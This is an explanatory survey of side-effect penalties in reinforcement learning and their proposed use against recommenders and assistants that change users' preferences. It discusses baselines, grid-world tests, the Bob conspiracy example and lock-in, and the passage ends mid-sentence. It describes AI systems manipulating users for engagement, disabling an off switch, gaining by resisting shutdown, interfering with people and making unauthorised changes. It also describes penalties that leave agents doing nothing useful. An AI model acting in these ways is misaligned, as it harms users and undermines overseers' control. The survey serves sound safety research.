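# Penalising AI systems for changing people's preferences: impact measures applied to human minds

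## Penalising side effects, and treating a person's preferences as one of them

An impact measure, also called a side-effect penalty, is a penalty that discourages an AI system from changing things its task did not require it to change. The designer subtracts the penalty from the system's reward, and larger changes incur larger penalties. Researchers developed impact measures for physical and digital environments, where a robot might knock something over or a virus remover might delete the wrong files. Some of them have since proposed applying these measures to people, so that a recommender system or an assistant loses reward when it changes what its users want.

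The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which trains software, called the *agent*, by trial and error using a numerical score. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule that picks an action for each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase total reward, without regard to anything the reward leaves out. A *side effect* is a change to the surroundings that the task did not require.

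*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with an agent that has to get from point A to point B as fast as possible, with a vase standing on the shortest route. A detour would take only a moment longer, but the reward depends only on time, so training produces an agent that takes the shortest route and breaks the vase. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, then another for lamps, and so on, but nobody can list every object in advance. Impact measures are attractive because one general penalty might cover all of them.

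A flat ban on irreversible changes would be simpler. It fails on an example that Krakovna and colleagues set beside the vase, an agent whose task is to make an omelette. Eggs do not unbreak, so under a ban the agent could never cook, however much reward the omelette carried. They therefore put a price on change. At every step the agent receives

r − β · d(actual state, baseline state)

Here r is the ordinary task reward. The formula compares the actual state with a *baseline* state, and the *deviation measure* d gives the distance between them as a number. β sets how much reward the formula subtracts for each unit of distance. Suppose the short cut through the vase is worth 2 points, the omelette is worth 50, and breaking the vase or the eggs counts as one unit of deviation, penalised once. With any β between 2 and 50, the system avoids the vase and still makes the omelette. A β of 1 is too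 low to stop it breaking the vase, while a β of 60 is so high that it won't break the eggs either.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents built on large language models that do one another favours, some of which harm an absent team. An explicit side-effect penalty on the harmful favours cut the rate of harm among so-called trap favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same margin. The penalty covered a harm that its designers had named beforehand, which is easier than penalising change in general, yet more than half of the harm remained.

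### What the penalty measures, and from where

There are many ways to define d. Armstrong (2017), in *Low impact versus low side effects*, describes the simplest, which is to list a huge number of variables, such as stock prices and air pressure, and add up their weighted deviations. Krakovna and colleagues prefer to count the states the agent could have reached from the baseline but can now reach only with more difficulty, or not at all. Their measure penalises breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty in both cases.

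The weights depend on what the designer wants to prevent. Armstrong imagines that the average temperature on Venus rises by one degree while an AI is looking for a cure for cancer. This hardly matters if the aim is to avoid *bad* side effects, since most people would accept slightly different weather on Venus in exchange for the cure. But it is a disaster if the AI is supposed to have little effect on anything, because only an immensely powerful system could have caused it. Penalties on preference change serve the first aim. They give a person's preferences a large weight because those preferences matter to the person, however easy they are to change.

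The baseline is where most of the disagreement lies. Three candidates recur:

- The *starting-state baseline* compares the world with how it was when the agent was switched on.
- The *inaction baseline* compares it with how it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline* compares it with how it would be if the agent had done nothing in its latest step only.

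"Doing nothing" here means taking the *no-op*, a special action that Krakovna and colleagues assume has the same effect as turning the agent off for one time step.

The starting state and the inaction baseline are the same in a room where nothing moves unless the agent moves it. They differ once other people or processes are at work, and Krakovna and colleagues built small test worlds to show the problems with each. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) rejects the starting state as a baseline because the penalty might then fall on changes that the agent did not cause, and uses the stepwise inaction baseline instead. Its penalty compares the estimated value of the agent's chosen action with the estimated value of doing nothing at that moment, and applies only to changes for the worse.

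### Why a system gains by changing its user

The training procedure treats the person using an AI system as part of its environment. Armstrong saw early that this could defeat a side-effect penalty completely. An AI that loses reward for straying from a baseline world might find that the easiest way back is to take control of every human brain. It would incur a small penalty for the metal in people's heads, but could then direct all human behaviour so that everything else the penalty measures matched the baseline. Armstrong offers this as a trivial example of a bad trade-off, but it shows that an AI can still use people's minds as tools when a penalty gives weight to objects and little to minds.

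Recommender systems have a milder and more realistic version of the problem. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) start from the growing use of reinforcement learning to raise long-term engagement. A short-sighted recommender picks whatever the user is most likely to engage with now. When a recommender is trained on total engagement over many sessions, the way its current recommendations change the user's preferences also matters, because later engagement counts towards the total.

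Some tastes also yield more reward than others. One interest may have more material available than another, or a strong appetite for one kind of content may produce more clicks than a mild liking for several. In the simulation that Carroll and his co-authors built, users with certain tastes choose less randomly, which makes them easier to serve. A policy that moves people towards the tastes that yield more reward will score higher, so training favours it even if nobody intended this. Carroll and his co-authors wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice had yet to be measured.

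The incentive to change people's preferences emerges with longer training horizons because changing someone usually means fewer clicks at first. The user may dislike the first few items, or the system may pass up easy clicks while it changes them. A system that counts only the next click never recovers those lost clicks. Over hundreds of clicks, even a slight increase in how often the user clicks can make up for them.

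### The conspiracy example

To study such cases, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. In the standard model, the Markov decision process, an agent moves among states by taking actions, and a single fixed function assigns the rewards. Their *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

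- a set of external states s;
- a set of cognitive states θ;
- a set of actions a;
- a rule giving the probability of the next s and the next θ, given the present s, θ and a;
- a family of reward functions, one for each θ.

The cognitive state θ consists of the preferences, beliefs and moods that affect how a person evaluates what happens. Since θ appears in the transition rule, the system can change it, just as it can move a box. And since each value of θ has its own reward function, a person can judge the same event good at breakfast and bad at dinner. The model does not specify which evaluation counts, so the designer has to choose.

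One tempting choice is *real-time reward*, in which the person evaluates each step according to their cognitive state at that step, and the system maximises the sum of these evaluations. Carroll and colleagues interpret recommenders trained on long-run engagement as already doing this, since every click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

Their toy example concerns Bob, who has two possible cognitive states. In his ordinary state, he does not want to see conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can either expose him to them, which makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which keeps him in or returns him to his ordinary state. Ordinary Bob rates exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once converted, he rates exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100.

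The first exposure gives a real-time reward of −100, because ordinary Bob evaluates it. Every later exposure gives 100, because by then converted Bob is evaluating. Leaving him alone gives 10 at every step.

| Steps | Expose Bob every time | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 5 | 300 | 50 |

When the horizon is three steps or longer, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. Carroll and colleagues give the same threshold in their main text. The figure of 10 for doing nothing comes from the rewards they print for an example they describe as mathematically identical to Bob's, in which an AI personal trainer nudges a tired woman called Diana to exercise. One table in their appendix lists influencing Bob as optimal at every horizon, which is inconsistent with these numbers.

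A defender of real-time reward could object that the example is rigged. If conversion is really so bad for Bob, his ordinary self should rate it far below −100, and lower still when a long future is at stake. Carroll and colleagues answer that converted Bob could then raise his ratings, ordinary Bob could lower his again, and this would never end. They add that summing the ratings assumes that the scores of a person's different selves can be compared, which philosophers and economists dispute. Their answer refutes the claim that real-time reward is obviously right. It also means that nobody should read much into the figures −100 and 100, and Carroll and colleagues treat their examples as existence proofs, not as estimates of how real people behave.

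The incentive does not depend on those figures. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a simple class of settings with two cognitive states, no randomness, and no way back from the second state to the first. If some policy earns a higher long-run average reward after the change than any policy can earn without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes the person. Bob's case falls just outside this class because he recovers when the system stops, but the arithmetic is the same.

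### A preference in place of the vase

Carroll and colleagues made the link to impact measures in their 2022 paper. They wrote that their starting question is similar to the one in the side-effects literature, citing Krakovna's work among others. They ask how a designer can prevent unwanted changes in someone's preferences when the reward function will not fully account for how good or bad those changes are. They introduced the term *safe shifts* for courses of preference change that the designer trusts, and stated that these correspond to the choice of baseline.

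| Side effects on objects | Side effects on a person |
|---|---|
| The vase | What the person wants |
| The vase is broken | The preference has changed |
| The no-op: the agent is off for a step | The system is absent from the person's life |
| The baseline state of the room | The preferences the designer trusts for comparison |
| β: the price of disturbing the room | The price of disturbing the person |

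To apply the penalty to Bob, let the deviation be 1 at any step that leaves him a conspiracy theorist and 0 otherwise. Each profitable exposure now earns 100 − β. With β at 50, conversion is still worthwhile, but only if the interaction lasts at least six steps. At six steps, it earns 100 points, against 60 for leaving him alone. With β at 90 or more, conversion is never worthwhile, because Bob yields no more per step afterwards than he would if left alone, so the initial loss is never recovered. In the vase example, β only had to outweigh the gain from a single short cut, but converting Bob brings repeated gains, so the penalty has to be repeated too.

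That difference makes the analogy between preference change and other side effects inexact. The agent would earn the same reward if the vase were out of its way, but under real-time reward, Bob's conversion is the source of the extra reward. A penalty on preference change therefore often has to counteract the system's main source of gain, and a small β that protects the vase may do little to protect Bob's preferences.

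Preference changes also differ from physical side effects in other ways. Everyone agrees that a broken vase is worse than a whole one, but a changed preference may be an improvement, and some people use an educational or therapeutic system because they hope to change. Preferences also can't be observed directly, so in 2022 Carroll and his co-authors had to infer them from clicks, using an assumed rule for how people choose from a list.

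In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) reject the idea that preference change is a side effect. They keep the DR-MDP's central feature, which is to model preferences as a variable that the system's actions can change, and they track beliefs separately. Drawing on decades of psychology and economics, they argue that people construct their preferences through interaction, so any system that structures the interaction will shape them. They consider this influence "neither bad nor avoidable" and argue that designers should govern it by limiting how a system may change someone. One limit concerns conflict between a person's short-term wants and long-term commitments, and another concerns the person's later regret.

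This is a problem for any designer who hopes to reduce d to zero. It is less of a problem for the formula, which penalises change but does not forbid it. However, the formula penalises changes the person would welcome at the same rate as changes they would hate, unless the baseline or the deviation measure distinguishes between them.

Carroll and colleagues proposed two uses for the quantity in 2022 and tried both, but only on simulated users. A company could compute it before deployment, by predicting how a candidate recommender would shift its users' preferences and flagging any shift far from the safe ones. Or it could subtract the quantity from the reward during training, so that the recommender learns to avoid such shifts. If the baseline is poor, a pre-deployment test can waste a reviewer's time or let a bad system through. Training requires a more accurate measure, because the policy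 adapts to whatever the formula rewards, including its mistakes.

### A viewer who changes anyway

The choice of baseline makes no difference for Bob, because all three compare him with his ordinary state. He starts in that state, would have stayed in it had the system done nothing, and returns to it whenever the system does nothing for a step. The baselines differ when a person is changing for reasons unrelated to the system, as most people are.

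Take a viewer whose taste for some genre is a single number u. She begins at u = 0. Her taste rises by 1 at each step without any help, perhaps because her friends like the genre, and the system can add a push a of its own:

u(t+1) = u(t) + 1 + a

Over five steps with no push, her taste goes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. With a steady push of 1, it goes 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. A steady push of −1 cancels the drift and keeps her taste at 0.

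The simplest deviation measure is the absolute difference between u and the baseline. The starting-state baseline is 0 at every step. The inaction baseline equals the number of steps so far, since that is where her taste would be without the system. The stepwise inaction baseline is one more than her taste at the previous step, which includes the effect of the system's earlier pushes. After five steps with a steady push of 1, her taste is at 10, and the three baselines are 0, 5 and 9 respectively.

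## How the choice of baseline fails in simple test worlds

Each of these baselines gives an agent a different way to keep its penalty low, and some of those ways are worse than the side effect the designer was worried about. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in small grid worlds, where an agent moves one square at a time and good and bad behaviour are easy to tell apart. In the 2019 revision of their paper, they tested every combination of the three baselines and three deviation measures.

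The agents learned by *tabular Q-learning*, a method that keeps a table with one entry for each combination of state and action, and updates an entry each time the agent sees the result of taking that action in that state. Each agent had 10,000 attempts at its task, exploring less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all after that. A performance score, which the agent never received, measured whether it had done its job safely. On the rescaled score, 1 represents the behaviour the designers wanted and 0 the bad behaviour that each world tests for. The published figures are averages over 20 runs with different random seeds.

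For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best performance. This favoured the penalties, since a designer in the real world has no hidden score to tune against. When a penalty scored 0, none of the eight values had done better.

### Three ways to measure the distance

Two of the deviation measures rest on *reachability*, which expresses how easily the agent can get from state x to state y:

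R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᵣ^N that any policy achieves

N is the number of steps the agent takes to reach a state, and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γᵣ at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. With γᵣ at 1, the undiscounted case, distance has no effect, and any state the agent is certain to reach eventually has a reachability of 1.

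- *Unreachability* is 1 − R(actual; baseline), or how hard it would be to get back to the baseline.
- *Relative reachability*, the measure Krakovna and colleagues prefer, is the average, over all states s, of max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0), or how much reachability the world's states have lost.
- *Attainable utility* is the average, over a set of reward functions, of |V(baseline) − V(actual)|. V is the most reward the agent could collect from a state if that function were its goal.

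Krakovna and colleagues took attainable utility from work by Alexander Turner and others. The measure's reward functions can be arbitrary and unrelated to the task, because an action that changes how well the agent could pursue many unrelated goals has probably changed much of the world.

A room with three vases shows how the two reachability measures differ. Each vase is either intact or broken, so there are eight possible arrangements, and the agent can reach all of them from the undamaged room. Breaking one vase puts four arrangements permanently out of reach, so undiscounted relative reachability gives a deviation of 4/8, or 0.5. Breaking all three puts seven out of reach and gives 0.875. Unreachability is 1 in both cases because the agent cannot restore the undamaged room.

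Relative reachability ignores gains because it uses a max, while attainable utility uses an absolute value and penalises a gain as heavily as a loss. Krakovna and colleagues tried each measure with both the max and the absolute value.

### Sushi: penalising changes the agent did not cause

The Sushi world is a conveyor-belt restaurant. After every action, the belt carries a dish one square to the right, and a hungry customer eats it if it reaches the end. The agent receives 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there just as quickly whether it avoids the dish or steps into the dish's square. Stepping into that square takes the dish off the belt and leaves the customer without a meal. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, since its reward is the same either way and it mostly happened to leave the dish alone.

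With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0. The agent cannot bring back a dish once someone has eaten it, so every state containing the dish becomes unreachable, and the penalty counts this loss as the agent's effect. The agent can avoid the loss by keeping the food from the customer, which is interference. The route that interferes earns the same task reward as the one that doesn't, so even a tiny penalty weight β makes the agent interfere, and tuning β would not help.

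The inaction and stepwise inaction baselines both gave near-perfect scores, because the customer also eats the dish in the imagined world where the agent does nothing. Unreachability passed even with the starting-state baseline, but only because the agent cannot return to the starting state whatever it does. The penalty therefore stays at its maximum of 1 and does not favour either route.

### Vase: undoing the task after collecting the reward

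In the Vase world, a vase moves along a conveyor belt and smashes at the far end unless the agent removes it in time. Removing it earns 50 points, and each episode lasts 20 steps. An agent with no penalty did well, scoring 0.98. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised using discounted unreachability or discounted relative reachability scored 0, because they took the vase off, collected the points and then put it back on the belt, where it broke.

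The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. Suppose, for illustration, that leaving the rescued vase in safety incurs a total penalty of 18β over the rest of the episode, while putting it back ends the penalty after four steps, at 4β. The agent then scores 50 − 18β for rescuing the vase for good, 50 − 4β for rescuing it and putting it back, and 0 for never touching it. The designer wanted the agent to leave the vase safe, but putting it back scores higher at every positive β, and never touching it scores highest once β exceeds 12.5.

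Some undiscounted measures did not lead to offsetting. The agent can always return the vase to the belt, so taking it off does not reduce reachability, and a measure that counts only permanent losses gives no penalty for the agent to offset. Such a measure also ignores every other reversible change. All the penalties that used absolute differences led to offsetting. The attainable utility penalty that ignored gains avoided it in some runs, which Krakovna and colleagues attributed to learning that had not converged.

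One proposed repair keeps the inaction baseline and rewards the agent in every state where the task is complete, so the agent loses reward if it undoes the task. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to outweigh the penalty on other harm done in those states. Many tasks also have no point at which they are complete. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has an incentive to prevent anyone from switching it off.

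The stepwise inaction baseline removes the incentive more directly. Once the vase is off the belt, the next step's comparison starts from a world where it is already off the belt, so leaving it there adds no further penalty. The penalty for the rescue applies at most once, when the agent earns the reward, and putting the vase back would be a new deviation. All the penalties with this baseline did well in the Vase world. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* gives much the same reason for choosing this baseline, and adds that an agent that does nothing then receives no penalty.

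### Box: small damage and large damage

The Box world tests the deviation measure. A box blocks the way to a goal worth 50 points, and each move loses the agent 1 point. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, where the agent can never get it out. A slightly longer path pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it back.

Unreachability scored 0 with every baseline, no better than having no penalty. Even after the harmless push, the agent cannot restore the exact earlier state, because once it has pushed the box back it is standing on the other side. Unreachability treats all irreversible changes alike, so both pushes receive the maximum penalty and the agent takes the shorter path. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1 with every baseline, since a box stuck in a corner rules out far more states than a box in the open.

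A fourth world, which Krakovna and colleagues borrowed, has an off switch that the agent can disable to reach its goal before the episode ends. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under the versions of relative reachability and attainable utility that ignore gains. In the comparison world someone turns the agent off, so staying on only adds to what it can reach, and those versions don't penalise additions. When gains were penalised as well, the agent left the switch working. But Krakovna and colleagues note that such a penalty can also discourage changes the designer wants the agent to make.

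### Delayed effects, and simulating what comes next

The stepwise baseline also fails, because it can miss delayed damage. Suppose the agent puts a vase *on* the belt. One step later the vase is still whole, so there is little or no damage to penalise. When the vase breaks, the comparison starts from a world where it was already on the belt, and it breaks there too. Unless something is added to the formula, it never penalises the agent for the breakage.

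Krakovna and colleagues repair this with *inaction rollouts*. After each action, they simulate two futures in which the agent does nothing more. One begins from the actual state and the other from the baseline state. They replace the value of each starting point with a weighted average along its simulated future:

RV = (1 − γ) · (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …)

V₀ is the value of the state now, V₁ its value one step later, and so on. Suppose an intact vase is worth 1, a broken one is worth 0, and γ is 0.9. If the vase will break two steps after the agent puts it on the belt, the discounted average value is 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 for the actual future and 1 for the baseline future. The deviation is therefore 0.81 as soon as the agent puts the vase on the belt, while the vase is still whole.

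The discount factor γ determines how much delayed effects count towards the penalty. If the vase takes 20 steps to break, the deviation is about 0.12 with a γ of 0.9 and about 0.82 with a γ of 0.99. A simpler method compares the two futures at one fixed moment, but it misses anything that happens later.

Rollouts need a good simulator, and the test worlds had a perfect one. The recursive formula that Krakovna and colleagues used to compute the rollouts works only where nothing happens by chance, so they could not test the stepwise baseline in the off-switch world, where some events are random. Lindner and colleagues also object to the assumption that the agent does nothing after its current action. An agent that jumps would be penalised for a fall, because its simulated future never includes the landing. They suggest simulating what the agent plans to do next, and leave the design of such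 rollouts to future research.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the counterexample of an agent driving along a winding road. If it does nothing at any point, the car crashes. The crash becomes the baseline, so the agent is not penalised for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. A measure that penalises gains as well as losses is worse, because it also penalises the agent for keeping the car on the road.

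Replacing the no-op with "follow the road" solves the problem for cars, but the designer then has to find a safe default for each task. Lindner and colleagues make the same point about motorway driving. They add that the older inaction baseline does not help either if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. They regard safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control as an open problem.

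Lindner and colleagues next consider worlds where small causes have large effects. If walking across a room changes next month's weather, almost any action leads to a world very different from the baseline. A high β then stops the agent from acting at all, while a low β may allow real damage along with the harmless changes. Better prediction makes the problem worse, because the agent foresees more of the differences. They favour Armstrong's idea of comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, which would cancel out much of the random variation. They knew of no working implementation.

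β is hard to set even in calmer worlds. A cautious designer might start with a high value and lower it in fixed steps until the agent does something useful. But the range of safe and useful values can be narrow, and a single step may skip it, so that the agent goes from doing nothing to doing harm.

### Clinginess, and effects that pass through people

Early discussions of impact measures called interference *clinginess*, a term that highlights the difficulty of assigning responsibility. This is harder when a person causes the damage than when a conveyor belt does, because the person makes a choice. For example, an agent might push a vase to the left, and someone might then choose to break it, which they could not have done if it had stayed where it was.

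If the penalty counts what people do in response to the agent, it includes any damage they do, and the agent can lower it by keeping people from reacting. If the penalty leaves those responses out, the agent can cause any amount of damage without penalty by getting people to do it. An agent might force someone at gunpoint to break a vase, or do something harmless after which they happen to break one. In both cases the agent acts and then a person acts, so telling them apart seems to require a judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

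The two sides of the dilemma may not be equally bad. Restraining people is itself a large effect, so a penalty that counts human responses might simply lead the agent to influence people less. That depends on the restraint adding more to the penalty than the reactions it prevents, which the formula does not guarantee. The stepwise baseline without rollouts misses delayed human responses, just as it misses the falling vase, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to protect a person's mind.

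### Larger worlds

The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impossible outside tiny worlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on the Game of Life, a grid where cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The paper described side effects as a large unsolved problem and argued that existing impact measures needed more research before they could work in large, changing worlds.

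In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried attainable utility there. Their agent earned reward for creating grey cells or removing red ones, and the reward did not depend on the fragile patterns of green cells. At each step, the penalty depended on the difference in value between the chosen action and doing nothing, under a single extra reward function that a neural network had derived from random exploration. The side-effect score was the distance between the final green cells and where they would have been if the world had been left undisturbed. A comparison agent was penalised for every cell that differed from its starting state.

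| Task | Attainable utility: side effects, against no penalty | Attainable utility: reward, against no penalty | Starting-state penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green ones nearby | 27.8% | at least equal | few side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal | fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create grey cells, many green ones nearby | 63% | lower | fewer side effects, less reward |
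| Create grey cells while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |

The last row is the most relevant to the choice of baseline. When only the agent changed the world, the starting-state penalty protected the green cells well, but once new cells appeared by themselves, an agent with this penalty wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. Attainable utility with a stepwise comparison gave its best all-round result in that same changing world. This partly addresses the worry about chaos, because a measure of what the agent can still achieve may change little even when thousands of individual cells end up somewhere different.

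The evidence has limits. Turner and colleagues tested their agents in the same environments used for training, and results varied with the random set of environments. In a second set of runs on the first task, the penalty reduced side effects to just over half the unpenalised agent's level, a much smaller improvement than in the table. Adding more reward functions worsened the results, contrary to earlier findings in toy worlds, and the researchers could not explain why. With a large enough penalty weight, the agent stopped moving.

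*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna et al., 2020) instead gives the agent an extra reward for preserving its ability to carry out tasks it might face later. The agent then has a reason to leave the vase whole, since a future task might involve it. The paper reports that this creates no incentive for interference, but leaves worlds with random events for later work. It also leaves open how to choose the future tasks, and suggests learning them from human feedback.

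### Impact measures and language-model agents

The basic method has changed little since. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes the field in the same terms, and the work it cites dates from 2017 to 2020. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable-utility penalty to agents built on language models. Its baseline is doing nothing or deferring, and its penalty weight adjusts automatically during use.

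The old problem of overly strong penalties has also reappeared. *RLVP* (2026), which combines penalties for bad steps with a reward for the final result, found that training on the penalty alone reduced task success to zero on every seed. The agents learned to do nothing useful, which the paper calls an "inaction trap".

Much current work on language-model agents replaces the no-op comparison with a check on whether the user permitted an action. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticketing tasks. It listed the changes the user had authorised for each task and counted any other change as collateral damage. For example, if an assistant is asked to cancel one meeting in a series and cancels the whole series, that counts as damage. Unauthorised changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The figure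 for successful runs falls to 4.1% without ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question first. The test measures whether a model stayed within its permissions, but not how much harm followed.

A permission list avoids several of the problems above. It does not treat the requested cancellation as a deviation, which an inaction baseline would, and nobody has to imagine a world in which the agent did nothing. It also catches harms that nobody foresaw, because anything not on the list counts as a deviation. But someone has to write a list for each task, and a general penalty was meant to avoid that work.

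Other safeguards still target irreversible change, the older concern. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes both software that blocks hard-to-undo actions and labels that mark a tool as destructive, though the labels are only advisory.

For reinforcement learning, the stepwise inaction baseline combined with attainable utility or relative reachability still has the best experimental support, though almost all of it comes from grid worlds. This baseline can also discourage offsetting that a designer would want. The table lists the known failures of each baseline. It omits the weakness of unreachability in the Box world, which no baseline fixes.

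| Baseline | Failure | Example | Proposed repair | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Interference | The agent keeps the sushi from the customer | Use an inaction baseline | The failures below |
| Starting state | Paralysis in a changing world | The SafeLife agent earns nothing once new cells appear | Use a stepwise comparison | Too large a penalty still stops the agent |
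| Inaction | Offsetting | The agent rescues the vase, then puts it back on the belt | Reward every state where the task is complete | The agent gains by resisting shutdown |
| Inaction, with gains ignored | Disabling the off switch | The agent stays on to reach its goal | Penalise gains too | Welcome changes also cost reward |
| Stepwise inaction | Blindness to delayed effects | The agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks later | Inaction rollouts | They need an accurate simulator |
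| Inaction and stepwise inaction | A disaster serves as the baseline | Spilled coffee costs nothing because the car would have crashed | Write a safe default for the task | Someone must do so for every task |
| Inaction and stepwise inaction | Every action counts as a large change | Walking across a room alters the weather | Compare probabilities of outcomes | Lindner and colleagues knew of no implementation |

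## Comparing people with who they were at the start

A designer who uses the starting-state baseline judges everything that happens to a user against the preferences the user had at the start. The viewer whose taste drifts by 1 at each step, for example, is compared with her original taste.

There are good reasons to compare a user with who she was at the start. Her preferences before the system acted are the only ones it cannot have shaped. They also look like the easiest to record, since a questionnaire or a first batch of clicks might be enough, whereas the inaction baselines require guessing what her life would have been like without the system. And because she held these preferences when she agreed to use the system, they are the best evidence of what she was agreeing to.

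Some people also want a system to hold them to their earlier preferences. Carroll and colleagues open their 2024 paper with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it is doing what she first asked, and economists have long studied how people bind their later selves in this way. Carroll and colleagues leave open which of her requests the assistant should follow. Unlike Alice, most users make no explicit request and only leave a record of what they happened to like when they signed up.

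A designer can use such a record in two ways, which can lead to opposite behaviour. One is to penalise the distance between the person's present preferences and their starting ones. The other is to score everything that happens by the starting preferences, with no separate penalty for changing the person.

### Keeping tastes where they are

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues listed initial preferences as their first candidate for a safe shift, and called the proposal "very crude". In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022), Dean and Morgenstern went further and made unchanged preferences the system's goal.

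They represent a person's taste as an arrow of length 1, and each item as another. The person's rating of an item is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, so it runs from −1 to 1. Seeing an item moves the taste towards it if the rating is positive and away from it if the rating is negative:

new taste = p + η · (p·q) · q, rescaled to length 1

Here p is the taste, q is the item, p·q is the rating, and η sets how strongly each item affects the person.

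Under this rule, the system can easily get high ratings by picking any item the person mildly likes and showing it repeatedly until they love it. Suppose the item lies 60 degrees from the person's taste and η is 0.5. The first rating is 0.5, and after five showings it is about 0.97. By then the person's taste has turned 47 degrees, and its match with the original has fallen from 1 to 0.68.

Dean and Morgenstern therefore reward the system for that match instead. Their algorithm chooses a mix of items whose effects on the person's taste roughly cancel out. For example, it might alternate between two items, one 30 degrees to each side of the person's taste. If the catalogue is varied enough and the system knows the starting taste, the total shortfall from a perfect score grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

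The system usually has to learn a person's starting preferences from their reactions, and every item it shows them to get a reaction also changes those preferences. This weakens the claim that starting preferences are easy to record, although Dean and Morgenstern give conditions under which the system can still work them out.

Their model also leaves out any change in taste that recommendations don't cause. A person the system left alone would never change, so the starting-state and inaction baselines coincide. The result shows that a recommender can avoid changing people who would otherwise stay the same, but it doesn't cover the viewer in the running example, who is changing anyway.

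### Lock-in

If the system leaves the viewer alone for five steps, the total deviation from her starting taste is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, and the system loses 15β for changes it did not cause. If it pushes by −1 at every step, her taste stays at 0 and it loses nothing. The penalty therefore rewards the system for interfering, just as it rewarded the agent that kept the sushi from the customer.

Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They adapted the term from "value lock-in", which other writers use for the worry that advanced AI could fix the values of whole societies in place. In their version, a system keeps one person in a state that person would otherwise have left.

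The incentive grows with the length of the relationship. A push at the first step lowers all five later deviations by 1, which cuts the total penalty by 5β, while a push at the last step cuts it by only β. Over a hundred steps, the first push cuts it by 100β. Holding someone back can therefore improve the system's total score, even at the loss of a fair amount of engagement, if the person is expected to remain a user for years. In a single short session there is little drift to penalise, so the starting-state baseline does little harm.

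### Scoring outcomes by the starting preferences

The second use drops the distance term. Carroll and colleagues call it the *initial-reward objective*, and the system maximises

R₀(step 1) + R₀(step 2) + R₀(step 3) + …

where R₀ is the person's evaluation as it stood at the start. Unlike real-time reward, this objective takes its scores from a fixed function, so changing the person cannot raise them directly.

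Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) explore a closely related idea in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, where they look for designs that give an agent nothing to gain by tampering with the process that produces its reward. Carroll and colleagues equate one of the algorithms from that paper with the initial-reward objective. They also see a resemblance to the philosopher Derek Parfit's "present-aim theory", which holds that people should act on the aims they have now, without giving special weight to those they will have later.

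Ordinary training methods can produce the same objective. A developer might first estimate what a user wants, then train a chatbot on long simulated conversations, using that initial estimate to score each conversation from start to finish. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained this way for a man who starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would learn to encourage those patterns, even if he would soon have begun to question them.

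Lock-in therefore also arises even without a penalty on change. Carroll and colleagues give another example, based on the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. The human player at first enjoys only delivering finished soups, but comes to like whatever task they do. If they put an onion in a pot, their taste moves halfway towards onions, and they will deliver fewer soups later. A robot that scores the game by the human's starting taste therefore has a reason to stop them picking up the onion. The incentive is weak because each delivery adds at most 1 point for taste, while a completed dish is worth 25, so blocking is worthwhile only when it barely lowers the team's score.

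The distance penalty that Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 is closely related to this objective. For each item the user chooses, it takes the value of that item under the user's present preferences and subtracts its value under the starting ones. An item worth 0.9 now and 0.4 at the start adds 0.5 to the distance. If a designer subtracts β times this distance from engagement, the result for each item is

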